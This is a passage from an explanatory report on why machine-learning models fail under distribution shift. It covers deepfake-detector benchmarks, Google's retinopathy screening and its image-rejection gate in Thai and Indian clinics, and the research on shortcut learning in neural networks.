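The new data differed from the old test sets in at least three ways. Artifacts such as silence may no longer have correlated with the label, which would be a change in P(artifact | label). Newer generators had made many of the fakes, which changes the distribution of fakes but not of real media. Websites had also recompressed much of the material, both real and fake.

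Broken shortcuts probably matter most for audio. All three audio detectors had earned their near-perfect scores on ASVspoof 2019, but one of them, AASIST, had an AUC of 0.43 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, which is below chance. A detector would score below chance if it relied on a cue that had reversed direction, as silence does in In-the-Wild. In-the-Wild is a different collection, though, so this is only a hint that a similar reversal lowered AASIST's score.

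Two of the open-source video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other clips. Fine-tuning on data that included such clips narrowed the gap to about 5%.

*AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, where chance is 50%. After retraining on 12,660 of the new images, a detector design from 2020 rose from 53% to 85%, and the team's new detector reached 88.5%. So the older designs could often learn to recognise the new fakes but had not been trained on suitable examples.

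The detectors' low scores before retraining may be partly due to the old shortcut of treating JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph, and not only to the generators. Ding and colleagues had re-encoded every image as a JPEG, which removes the difference in format, but a detector that had learned this shortcut would then accept nearly every fake. Eleven of the 15 did something close to this, accepting over 90% of the real images and catching fewer than 12% of the fakes. Grommelt and colleagues saw the same pattern with older generators.

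Recompressing an image can erase the traces its generator left, so even a detector that never used the JPEG cue can fail. The detectors that Grommelt and colleagues trained on equally compressed images averaged 67% accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95, 59% at quality 80 and 55% at quality 60.

Rubio and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a detector fails because transmission degraded the audio or because a shortcut it relied on stopped working. Degradation should affect all detectors, while the loss of a shortcut should affect only those that used it. In their tests, a mobile-phone codec raised the detection cost (a weighted sum of errors) by similar proportions for a detector trained on audio with ordinary silences and one trained partly on trimmed audio. Changing the silence in the test recordings raised the first detector's cost more than 60-fold, from 0.004 to about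 0.26, and the second's by about half, from 0.20 to 0.30. These ratios exaggerate the difference because the first detector's cost started so low.

No one has measured how much each cause contributed to the fall on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

### How detectors do in 2026

The scores from 2024 are now out of date. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 for a newer system on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images, about level with the best commercial model of 2024. But those images are two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system detects fakes from current generators.

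*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in support of false claims about events, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised image detectors had balanced accuracies between 50% and 67% on this set. Each scored 5 to 36 points below its own average on eight earlier benchmarks.

The two best of the ten detectors were B-Free, at 66.6%, and DDA, at 64.6%. Both were trained on real and fake images matched in content and processing. This doesn't prove that the matching helped, because the detectors differ in other ways too. Both still scored about 20 points below their earlier averages.

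Recompression by platforms is unlikely to explain most of that drop. B-Free scored 92.8% on WildRF, a benchmark of images taken from Reddit, X and Facebook after those sites compressed them. But *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) notes that WildRF's creators found the images through hashtags such as #photography and #midjourney. People may post different subjects under each hashtag, which could make the benchmark easier.

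General-purpose models that accept both images and text did better. Gemini-3.8-Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, at 79.2%, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Some of their advantage came from context, such as a watermark or caption, which can reveal a fake that looks convincing by itself. When Yu and colleagues cropped the surrounding post out of 126 of the fakes, the general-purpose models caught 13 percentage points fewer on average, while the specialised detectors caught 5 points more. The general-purpose models' training data may also have included some of these images, or articles debunking them. But the researchers limited or switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

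Small edits remain hard to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of the edited images. For 17 of these, most of the 24 systems they tested classified both the original and the edited image as real.

The accuracy of video detectors also depends heavily on the kind of fake. According to *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026), detectors built for manipulated faces perform much worse on general AI-generated video, while those that do well on general video have AUCs of about 0.5 on faces. *DF26* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.92 and 0.94 for two recent detectors on an established face benchmark, but lower scores on videos from newer generators.

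Journalists have found similar problems in commercial tools. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zalewa sieć coraz lepszymi fałszywkami. Detektory nie nadążają* describes a test in early 2026 in which the New York Times ran over 1,000 checks with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools caught some of the fakes, but none was reliable enough for a final verdict.

False alarms can also do harm. Webnews' *Deepfake, i software anti-fake sbagliano ancora troppo* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five tools. Two of them, Hive and Sightengine, correctly accepted all 15 untouched photographs, but labelled 27% of lightly retouched photographs as AI-generated. The other three labelled 80% to 93% of the retouched photographs as AI-generated. The retouching included small changes to brightness or contrast. Hive also gave a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin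 Netanyahu, a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, which fed false rumours of his death.

### When a compression trace is evidence

A compression trace can be useful evidence rather than a shortcut, depending on how often it occurs in real and fake files in the setting where people use the detector.

Suppose a newsroom asks contributors for original camera files. JPEG traces appear in 95% of the real submissions and 40% of the fake ones. Files without traces are then 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as common among the fakes as among the real files. If 1% of all submissions are fake, a file without traces has about an 11% chance of being fake. That is a good reason to ask the contributor more questions, but not to reject the picture, since the photographer may have exported it in another format.

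On a platform that compresses every upload, real and fake files alike have compression traces, so the traces can't help tell them apart. A detector trained on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes would still count those traces as evidence that an upload is real.

Silence is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether it contains real evidence that a recording is fake. Müller and colleagues consider it legitimate evidence in principle, since silence in a real recording includes faint noise from the room and the microphone that a speech generator may not reproduce well. They object only to the difference in the length of silence between real and fake recordings, and recommend giving both similar amounts. Rubio and colleagues instead assume that the silent parts hold few or no real traces of the generator.

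If Müller and colleagues are right, some of the extra error after trimming comes from losing real evidence. Trimming removes both the length of the silence and its background noise, so the trimming experiments can't show how much of the error this explains. Researchers could measure this by making the silences equally long in both classes and keeping the background noise.

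## Eye screening in clinics: a model whose accuracy held while images were rejected

The fake-media detectors classified every file, including recompressed ones that had lost the generator's traces. Developers can instead build a system that returns no result when the quality of an input is too low. Google did this with a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. On the photographs it accepted, the system was about as accurate in Thai and Indian clinics as in the laboratory. But in many clinics it rejected at least a fifth of the photographs, and those patients still needed an examination.

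### The laboratory test in 2016

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 128,175 photographs from EyePACS, a US screening service, and three Indian eye hospitals. Ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each photograph three to seven times. The network learned to detect retinopathy and macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and to predict whether a photograph was "fully gradable", meaning clear enough for a doctor to grade.

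The researchers tested the model on two other image sets. Patients counted as positive if they had at least moderate retinopathy or macular oedema, because they would need a referral or closer follow-up.

| Test set | Photographs | Not fully gradable | AUC on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS-1, United States | 9,946 | 1,158 (11.6%) | 0.991 |
| Messidor-2, France | 1,748 | 3 (0.2%) | 0.990 |

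The AUC barely changed on the French set, which was an external test. But almost every French photograph was clear, so the test gave no information about how the model performs on poor ones.

Gulshan and colleagues also analyzed the US set with ungradable photographs counted as positives, since those patients would need a referral too. The AUC was 0.974. At the stricter of their two thresholds, the network flagged 23% of the photographs, compared with 9% when they left out the ungradable ones. The laboratory data already suggested that poor photographs could more than double the number of referrals.

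### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle return one in under ten minutes.

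In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the system in 11 clinics. They visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses. They found that the system's quality thresholds conflicted with the quality of the photographs that clinics with few resources could produce.

Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected a photograph in which they saw no sign of disease, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. The system also had to upload each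 image, so a slow connection could delay screening. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that a rejected photograph no longer led automatically to a referral. Eye specialists began to review rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

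Human graders disagree about which photographs are usable, so some disagreement with the system was inevitable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader rejected 105 images, 30 of which two other graders both considered gradable.

### How a quality gate changes the errors

A quality gate is a check that lets an input through to the classifier only if it meets a threshold. Withholding a result in this way is called abstention. Let *A* mean that the gate accepts a photograph, *y* = 1 that the patient has the disease and *ŷ* = 1 that the classifier flags it. Then

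P(*ŷ* = 1 and *A* | *y* = 1) = P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, *A*) × P(*A* | *y* = 1).

The left side is the share of all patients with the disease whom the system detects. The first factor on the right is its sensitivity on accepted photographs, which studies report if they exclude ungradable ones. Poor lighting can greatly reduce the second factor while leaving the first almost unchanged.

The gate keeps the classifier's inputs closer to the clear photographs it performed well on. The distribution shift remains, but it now causes missing results instead of wrong ones. A missing result is usually safer than a false "no disease" because the nurse knows the patient still needs an examination, but this depends on the patient actually getting one.

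Training on high-quality scans, which MIT Technology Review gives as the reason for the rejections, is only part of the explanation. Graders had assessed the quality of 69,598 of the development photographs, and only 75% of those were fully gradable. The rejection rate also depends on where the developers set the threshold.

A gate also protects only against problems it can detect. A sharp photograph may pass even if it comes from an unfamiliar camera or shows a disease that was missing from the training labels. The gate can also fail under new conditions. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different product, developed on photographs of eyes with dilated pupils. Field workers in India used it on 20,489 eyes, with handheld cameras and without dilating the pupils. It recognised only 65% of the ungradable images and 63% of the eyes with disease that needed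 referral.

### Accuracy in the Thai screening programme

The field study ran alongside a prospective study, which tested the system on patients as they came for screening. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. A separate panel of retina specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

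| Reader | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) |
| Regional specialists | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |

These figures are for vision-threatening disease. The system found more cases than the regional specialists did, with a similar false-alarm rate. Its training photographs came from the United States and India, so this is good evidence that its accuracy carried over to another country.

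An earlier Thai test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), found a sensitivity of 97% on 25,326 stored photographs. The fall to 91% doesn't necessarily mean that the system did worse in live use, because the earlier test had a different target, moderate or worse retinopathy, and included only gradable images.

In the prospective study, 31.5% of patients were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This total doesn't show how many were referred only because their images were ungradable. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in this study were rejected. The study excluded people if staff couldn't photograph either eye, so neither the accuracy nor the referral figures include them.

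In a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that the benefits to care are "implied but unproven". For example, immediate results might make patients more likely to attend a referral, but the study didn't establish this. Patients might also find that no specialist is available to treat them.

### Two clinics with 1,000 patients each

Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 people, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The system has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% on the photographs it accepts. It rejects photographs from 20% of patients at one clinic and 40% at the other, and the disease is equally common among patients whose photographs are accepted and rejected. Both clinics refer everyone whose photograph is rejected, and the specialist's examination finds every case.

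| | 20% rejected | 40% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an accepted photograph | 800 | 600 |
| Accuracy on accepted photographs | 95% | 95% |
| Cases the system finds | 76 | 57 |
| Cases the system misses | 4 | 3 |
| Cases among rejected patients | 20 | 40 |
| Total found if every rejected patient attends | 96 | 97 |
| Total found if half of them attend | 86 | 77 |
| People without the disease whom the clinic refers | 216 | 387 |

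Whether the system's performance transferred between the two clinics depends on which patients researchers count. A study that counted only accepted photographs would report identical performance at both, while one that counted everyone who came would report that the system found 76% of cases at one clinic and 57% at the other.

If *r* is the rejection rate, *s* the sensitivity on accepted photographs and *f* the share of rejected patients who attend the examination, the share of cases found is

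(1 − *r*)*s* + *rf*.

The clinic with more rejections therefore finds fewer cases whenever *f* is below *s*. If every rejected patient attends, that clinic finds slightly more cases, but it also sends 171 more people without the disease to a specialist. The change of procedure in Thailand improves on both outcomes, because a specialist can often decide the case from the photograph and records without the patient having to travel.

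Two studies help check the assumption that disease is equally common among rejected patients. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* examined 799 patients of a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had a dilated eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph. About 3% had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, and another 3% or so were diagnosed with macular oedema. The researchers concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among these patients than among others. But the study included only patients who attended the dilated examination, and those who did not attend may have differed.

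In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, 62% of 3,567 people with ungradable images had no retinopathy at their next screening, and 10% had retinopathy. The other 28% had ungradable images again, so a repeat photograph could not replace an examination for them.

### The audit in India

The Indian hospital group Aravind used Google's system, by then named ARDA, to screen more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the system on random samples of these patients' photographs, drawn about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. Three US ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each photograph. The final sample had 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites.

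| Condition | Cases in the sample | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 146 | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| The same, or macular oedema | 398 | 95.9% | 94.9% |

ARDA rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists considered 13.1% ungradable. It rejected 32.5% of the photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of the rest, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set the threshold for rejecting photographs to favour diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different one.

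The 97.0% sensitivity covers only gradable photographs. ARDA graded four of the severe or proliferative cases as moderate. Four misses among all 146 cases would give a sensitivity of 97.3%, whereas 97.0% fits a total of about 134, so the gate had probably rejected about a dozen. If so, ARDA identified about 130 of the 146 as severe or proliferative, or 89%.

All 146 cases still qualified for referral, because clinics referred patients with moderate retinopathy or an ungradable eye, so Brant and colleagues report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. The rate for these 146 people is 97% if the calculation leaves out rejected cases, 89% if it counts them as not found, and 100% if it counts them as referred. The 100% reflects the referral rule as much as the classifier, and it doesn't show how many patients went to the appointment.

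The dozen severe cases that ARDA rejected also provide a check on the assumption in the worked example. ARDA rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. The dozen severe cases are about 3% of these, close to the 3.7% among all gradable photographs. The same check is impossible for photographs that neither ARDA nor the ophthalmologists could grade.

The rejection rate for photographs can differ from the share of patients who left without a result. Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then dilate the pupils, which would lower that share, but one ungradable eye was enough for a referral, which would raise it.

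### What expert grading of a sample can establish

Brant and colleagues sampled photographs at random, regardless of ARDA's result, so they could estimate how often it missed disease. An audit of only flagged patients could find false alarms but not missed cases. The sample also covered rural sites and cameras from three manufacturers. The study is strong evidence that ARDA's average accuracy on gradable photographs stayed high in routine use.

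The study is weaker evidence about the hardest photographs because the researchers kept only those on which all three graders reached a consensus. If ARDA made more mistakes on the photographs they dropped, the published accuracy is too high. The ophthalmologists also graded the same photographs as ARDA, so both would miss disease outside the camera's field of view. And they judged macular oedema from fatty deposits near the centre of the retina, which is less reliable than using a scan of the retina's layers.

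The audit might also have missed a temporary failure. The 146 severe or proliferative cases came from about 18 quarters, roughly eight per quarter. If ARDA's sensitivity had dropped to 80% for one quarter, that quarter's sample would have had about an even chance of including no more than one missed case. Pooling the quarters gives a more precise average but can hide such a drop. To detect it quickly, a hospital would need to grade many more photographs, which is expensive.

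Aravind had also supplied some of the original training photographs, so the audit is a weaker test than the Thai study of how well the model works at a new institution. The audit's authors include staff of Google, Aravind and Verily, the Google sister company that obtained European approval for ARDA. They recommend that other companies publish the same kind of data, and believe theirs was the first large report of its kind for an eye-screening system.

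### Rejection rates with other cameras and systems

ARDA rejected far fewer photographs in *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), which tested three systems on 188 photographs of 94 people in remote Western Australia. ARDA rejected four photographs (2.1%), while ophthalmologists considered 14 ungradable, and it flagged all 39 gradable photographs that showed disease needing referral. SELENA+, a system from Singapore, rejected almost 13%, but ophthalmologists could grade more than half of the photographs it rejected.

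The sample is small, and the researchers ran ARDA later, in batches. Still, rejection rates of 2% and 21% for the same product suggest that rejection depends heavily on the clinic. The Australian service used one automated table-top camera and dilated pupils when necessary. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of 700 people photographed with a handheld camera, dilation cut the share of people with at least one ungradable eye from 31.0% to 11.4%.

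Systems with similar sensitivity can also create very different amounts of work. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of proliferative retinopathy, but the share of visits they flagged ranged from 23% to 74%. Human graders in that programme check the flagged photographs, so extra flags take up staff time before any patient has to travel.

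Google has since licensed its model to partners in India and Thailand, with a goal of six million free screenings over ten years, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand*. If 2% of those screenings produced no result, about 120,000 would need a follow-up for that reason alone, and at 21%, about 1.26 million would.

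## Why neural networks learn artifacts

Google's eye-screening system stayed accurate on the photographs it accepted. Many models in the other cases lost accuracy because they had learned an artifact, such as a sensor's drift, a hospital's stain or a stretch of silence. These artifacts have little in common physically, but the networks learned them all through the same kind of training, which provides no way to distinguish an artifact from the intended signal.

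Developers train a classifier by lowering its average loss, a measure of how badly its outputs fit the labels. With labels *y* = +1 or −1 and an output *f*(*x*), the usual choice is

*L* = E[log(1 + exp(−*y* *f*(*x*)))],

where E is the average over the training examples. The loss falls when the outputs fit the labels better, whatever part of the input makes that possible. If an artifact and the real signal predict the labels equally well, a model can reach the same loss with either. If the artifact adds information that the signal lacks, using both gives a lower loss than using the signal alone.

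### Why networks often learn the artifact first

Training usually starts from small weights and proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The steeper the slope, the larger the move. The arithmetic is easy to follow in a linear (logistic) model, which multiplies each feature *x*ⱼ by a weight *w*ⱼ and adds up the results. Its downward slope for *w*ⱼ is

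E[*y* *x*ⱼ / (1 + exp(*y* *f*(*x*)))].

The factor 1/(1 + exp(*y* *f*(*x*))) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. When all the weights are zero, this probability is ½ for every example, so the slope is half of E[*y* *x*ⱼ].

Suppose an artifact has values of +5 or −5 and a signal has values of +1 or −1. The artifact's sign matches the label in 90% of examples, and the signal's sign matches it in 98%.

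| Feature | Matches the label | E[*y* *x*] |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact, ±5 | 90% | 5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 4.0 |
| Signal, ±1 | 98% | 1 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.96 |

The signal is the better predictor, but the artifact's weight grows about four times as fast. The artifact's values are also five times as large, so after the first step the artifact contributes about 21 times as much to the output.

When the two features disagree, the prediction follows the one that contributes more. If their errors are independent and the step size is 0.1, the artifact contributes more for roughly the first 120 steps, and the model is right 90% of the time. After that, the signal contributes more and accuracy rises to 98%. With unlimited data and training, the signal's contribution converges to ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, and the artifact's to ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.2.

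Developers often rescale their inputs to remove differences in amplitude, but a model still learns an artifact faster when it is repeated across many pixels. If 25 pixels with values of ±1 all carry the artifact, the model learns it as fast as it would from one feature with values of ±5. For example, a stain tints a whole slide and compression leaves traces all over a photograph, while a small tumour covers only part of an image.

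### How fitting the artifact slows the signal

Each training example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Once the model fits an example using an artifact, that example has little effect on any other weight.

In the example above, the best model that uses only the artifact gives the wrong label a probability of 10% on the examples where the artifact is right, and 90% on the rest. The average probability of the wrong label is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start. The slope for the signal's weight therefore falls from 0.48 to 0.17, so the model can still learn the signal, but more slowly.

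If the artifact matched every label, the slope would keep falling. By the time the artifact contributed 5 to the output, the slope for the signal would be about 0.006. The COVID-19 X-ray collections had such an artifact, because an image's source determined its diagnosis.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper considers two features that appear only in one class, one in every example of the class and the other in a fraction of them. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the trained network isn't confident about an example that has only the rarer one.

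*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect in a network with 500 hidden units and two input features. When the two classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both features and learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them. The network now relied almost entirely on the horizontal feature, and its boundary ran very close to the training points. Longer training, a different optimiser and common methods against overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not restore the curved boundary. Penalising large outputs did, because the network could no longer keep lowering its loss by increasing its outputs through one feature.

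According to the paper, starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature is just as reliable in production, ignoring weaker ones protects the model from overfitting.

### When more training does not help

In the two-feature example, the model eventually relies more on the signal than on the shortcut. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that even a linear model with a perfect signal available can fail to do this. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 features: a signal that always matched the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 features of noise.

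The model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on those where it was wrong.

The model had memorised the exceptions, of which there were about 100 in the training set. It could do so because the noise features gave each one a nearly unique pattern. Gradient descent favoured this solution because, once a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, it moves towards the smallest weights for which *y* *f*(*x*) is at least 1 on every training example. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, and Puli and colleagues prove that combining it with noise can take smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the signal.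 Their proof requires few exceptions, many noise features and a large enough shortcut.

One proposed remedy is to use loss functions that also penalise a model for being too confident, which pushes *y* *f*(*x*) towards the same value on every example. In one linear task, if there are more examples than features, only a model that uses the signal alone can make these values equal. The new losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and language tasks, without anyone labelling the shortcut.

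### Simple features

Neural networks can combine features in more complex ways than linear models can, but they tend to use simple features even when complex ones predict better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is high for one class and low for the other, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature.

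In one experiment, a simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time, while each of many seven-band features could predict it perfectly. Networks trained on all the features were about 95% accurate. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the simple feature between examples, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the other features. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy.

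Another experiment used images with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Averaging several networks did not solve the problem in these datasets, because each network relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which adds examples altered to fool the network, did not solve it either.

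In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can explain failures on real data only if the artifacts there are simpler than the signal, which Shah and colleagues only hypothesize. That is plausible for the gas sensors, where a linear classifier could identify the gas from drift alone.

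### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect whether a network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input, which depends on things like the feature's size, how often it is repeated and how simply the input encodes it.

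The researchers generated data from two hidden features and varied how predictive and how available each one was. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent if it carries information, and counted only reliance beyond that as bias. Networks often relied too much on the more available feature, and if it was available enough, they relied on it more than on a more predictive one. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, and linear models had very little.

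Their theory gives a simple rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input). If feature *i* has amplitude *a*ᵢ and its average value is +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, measured in standard deviations, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

*a*ᵢ μᵢ.

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the network favors the less accurate feature if its amplitude is more than about 1.24 times as large. The rule gives which feature the network favors but not how strongly, and the preference could be tiny for such a small difference in amplitude. The rule also depends on several mathematical approximations.

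Hermann and colleagues' linear models were nearly unbiased, but their inputs varied only with the two hidden features. Unlike Puli and colleagues' dataset, those inputs contained no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A linear model can recover from an early preference for the artifact when its inputs are that clean, but real images and recordings contain plenty of noise.

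Networks showed the same preference with images. When ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified images by the colours of a circle and a square, it relied too much on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, improved their performance on birds in mismatched surroundings, such as waterbirds on land.

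The two properties can be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability differently and found that it rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training set may contain too little information to determine which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights.

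They contrast this with a structural conflict, in which the best possible model of the training data has to use the artifact. Their example is the ink that surgeons draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The surgeon may know things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink improves predictions on the training data even for a model that reads the lesion perfectly. Every well-trained model should then have the same fault, and training again with a new random seed won't remove it.

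Underspecification instead produces models that score alike on the internal test but perform differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues found this in models that differed only in their random seed, across image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Underspecification may also partly explain why two closely related networks in Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray study scored so differently on the same external collection, although their designs also differed.

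Availability makes the outcome of training less random than it might seem, since it pushes most runs towards whichever rule is easiest to learn.

### Planting an artifact in skin images

Researchers can measure a network's reliance on an artifact most directly by inserting the artifact themselves. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) did this with 24,536 photographs of skin lesions in nine classes. They made ten versions of the collection, adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and to no others. They then trained one network on each version.

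To measure reliance on the lens, each network was tested on images with the lens inserted at the same rate as in its training set, then on the clean images. Balanced accuracy differed between the two tests by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the lens on 10% of melanomas, 1.3 points at 40% and 7.0 points at 90%.

Those figures look small because balanced accuracy is normally the average of the model's accuracy on each class. Only the melanoma images differ between the two tests, and melanoma is one of nine classes. A 7-point drop in the average would then mean that the share of melanomas the network recognised fell by about 63 percentage points once the lens was gone.

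The lens appeared only in melanoma images, so it always indicated melanoma, whatever share of those images contained it. When 90% contained it, the network could lower its loss on most melanomas without using any features of the lesion, whereas at 10% it still had to learn what the other melanomas looked like.

Rane and colleagues used these networks to test ICON, a method for estimating how much a network relies on a known property, or concept, such as an artifact or a patient's sex. It works on the activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each image:

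1. An auditor records the activations for a few hundred images, along with each image's concepts and diagnosis.
2. A statistical method called partial least squares finds combinations of activations that vary together with combinations of the concepts and the diagnosis.
3. ICON divides the variance it can explain among the concepts and the diagnosis. If two of them overlap, the shared part goes to the stronger one.
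4. It reports the rest as unexplained, so all the shares add up to 1.

The third step is meant to prevent the common mistake of concluding that the network uses a concept because a small classifier, called a linear probe, can predict the concept from the network's activations. Auditors often train such probes, but a probe can also succeed because the concept is correlated with the diagnosis in the images chosen for the audit.

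Across the ten networks, the lens's share of the variance that ICON could explain in the final outputs rose from about 0% to 43%. The researchers also audited the network that had never seen the lens, using images in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. The lens's share under ICON stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the probe's total.

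Even in that clean network, the early layers encoded the lens because it was visible in the audit images, but the later layers filtered it out. An encoder can therefore carry information about an artifact, as the pathology foundation models do about the hospital, without the final prediction depending on it. In a network trained with the lens on 40% of melanomas, the lens still accounted for a large share of the signal all the way to the output.

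ICON measures only linear relationships and can't detect an artifact that nobody listed. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing from the list, or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly.

The researchers then applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed the final output mainly to sex, although the correlation between sex and binge drinking was only 0.23. When they trained a new network on a sample without that correlation, accuracy was 53.3%. A weak correlation can therefore account for most of a model's accuracy above chance if the real signal is also weak.

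### Skewed chest X-rays

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, selected training patients to create shortcuts that a network could learn. In one training set, for example, sex matched the diagnosis exactly. They compared networks trained on such sets with networks trained on similarly sized sets without the correlation, and tested both on a group of patients in which sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

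| Collection | Diagnosis | AUC, balanced training set | AUC, skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital | Heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | Pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Skewing the training data by age, body mass index, race, marital status or insurance also lowered the AUC. Skewing it by pacemakers was the exception and did not make the heart-failure model worse, even though a network could easily detect a pacemaker in an X-ray. This may be chance, because few patients had pacemakers and the uncertainty is large.

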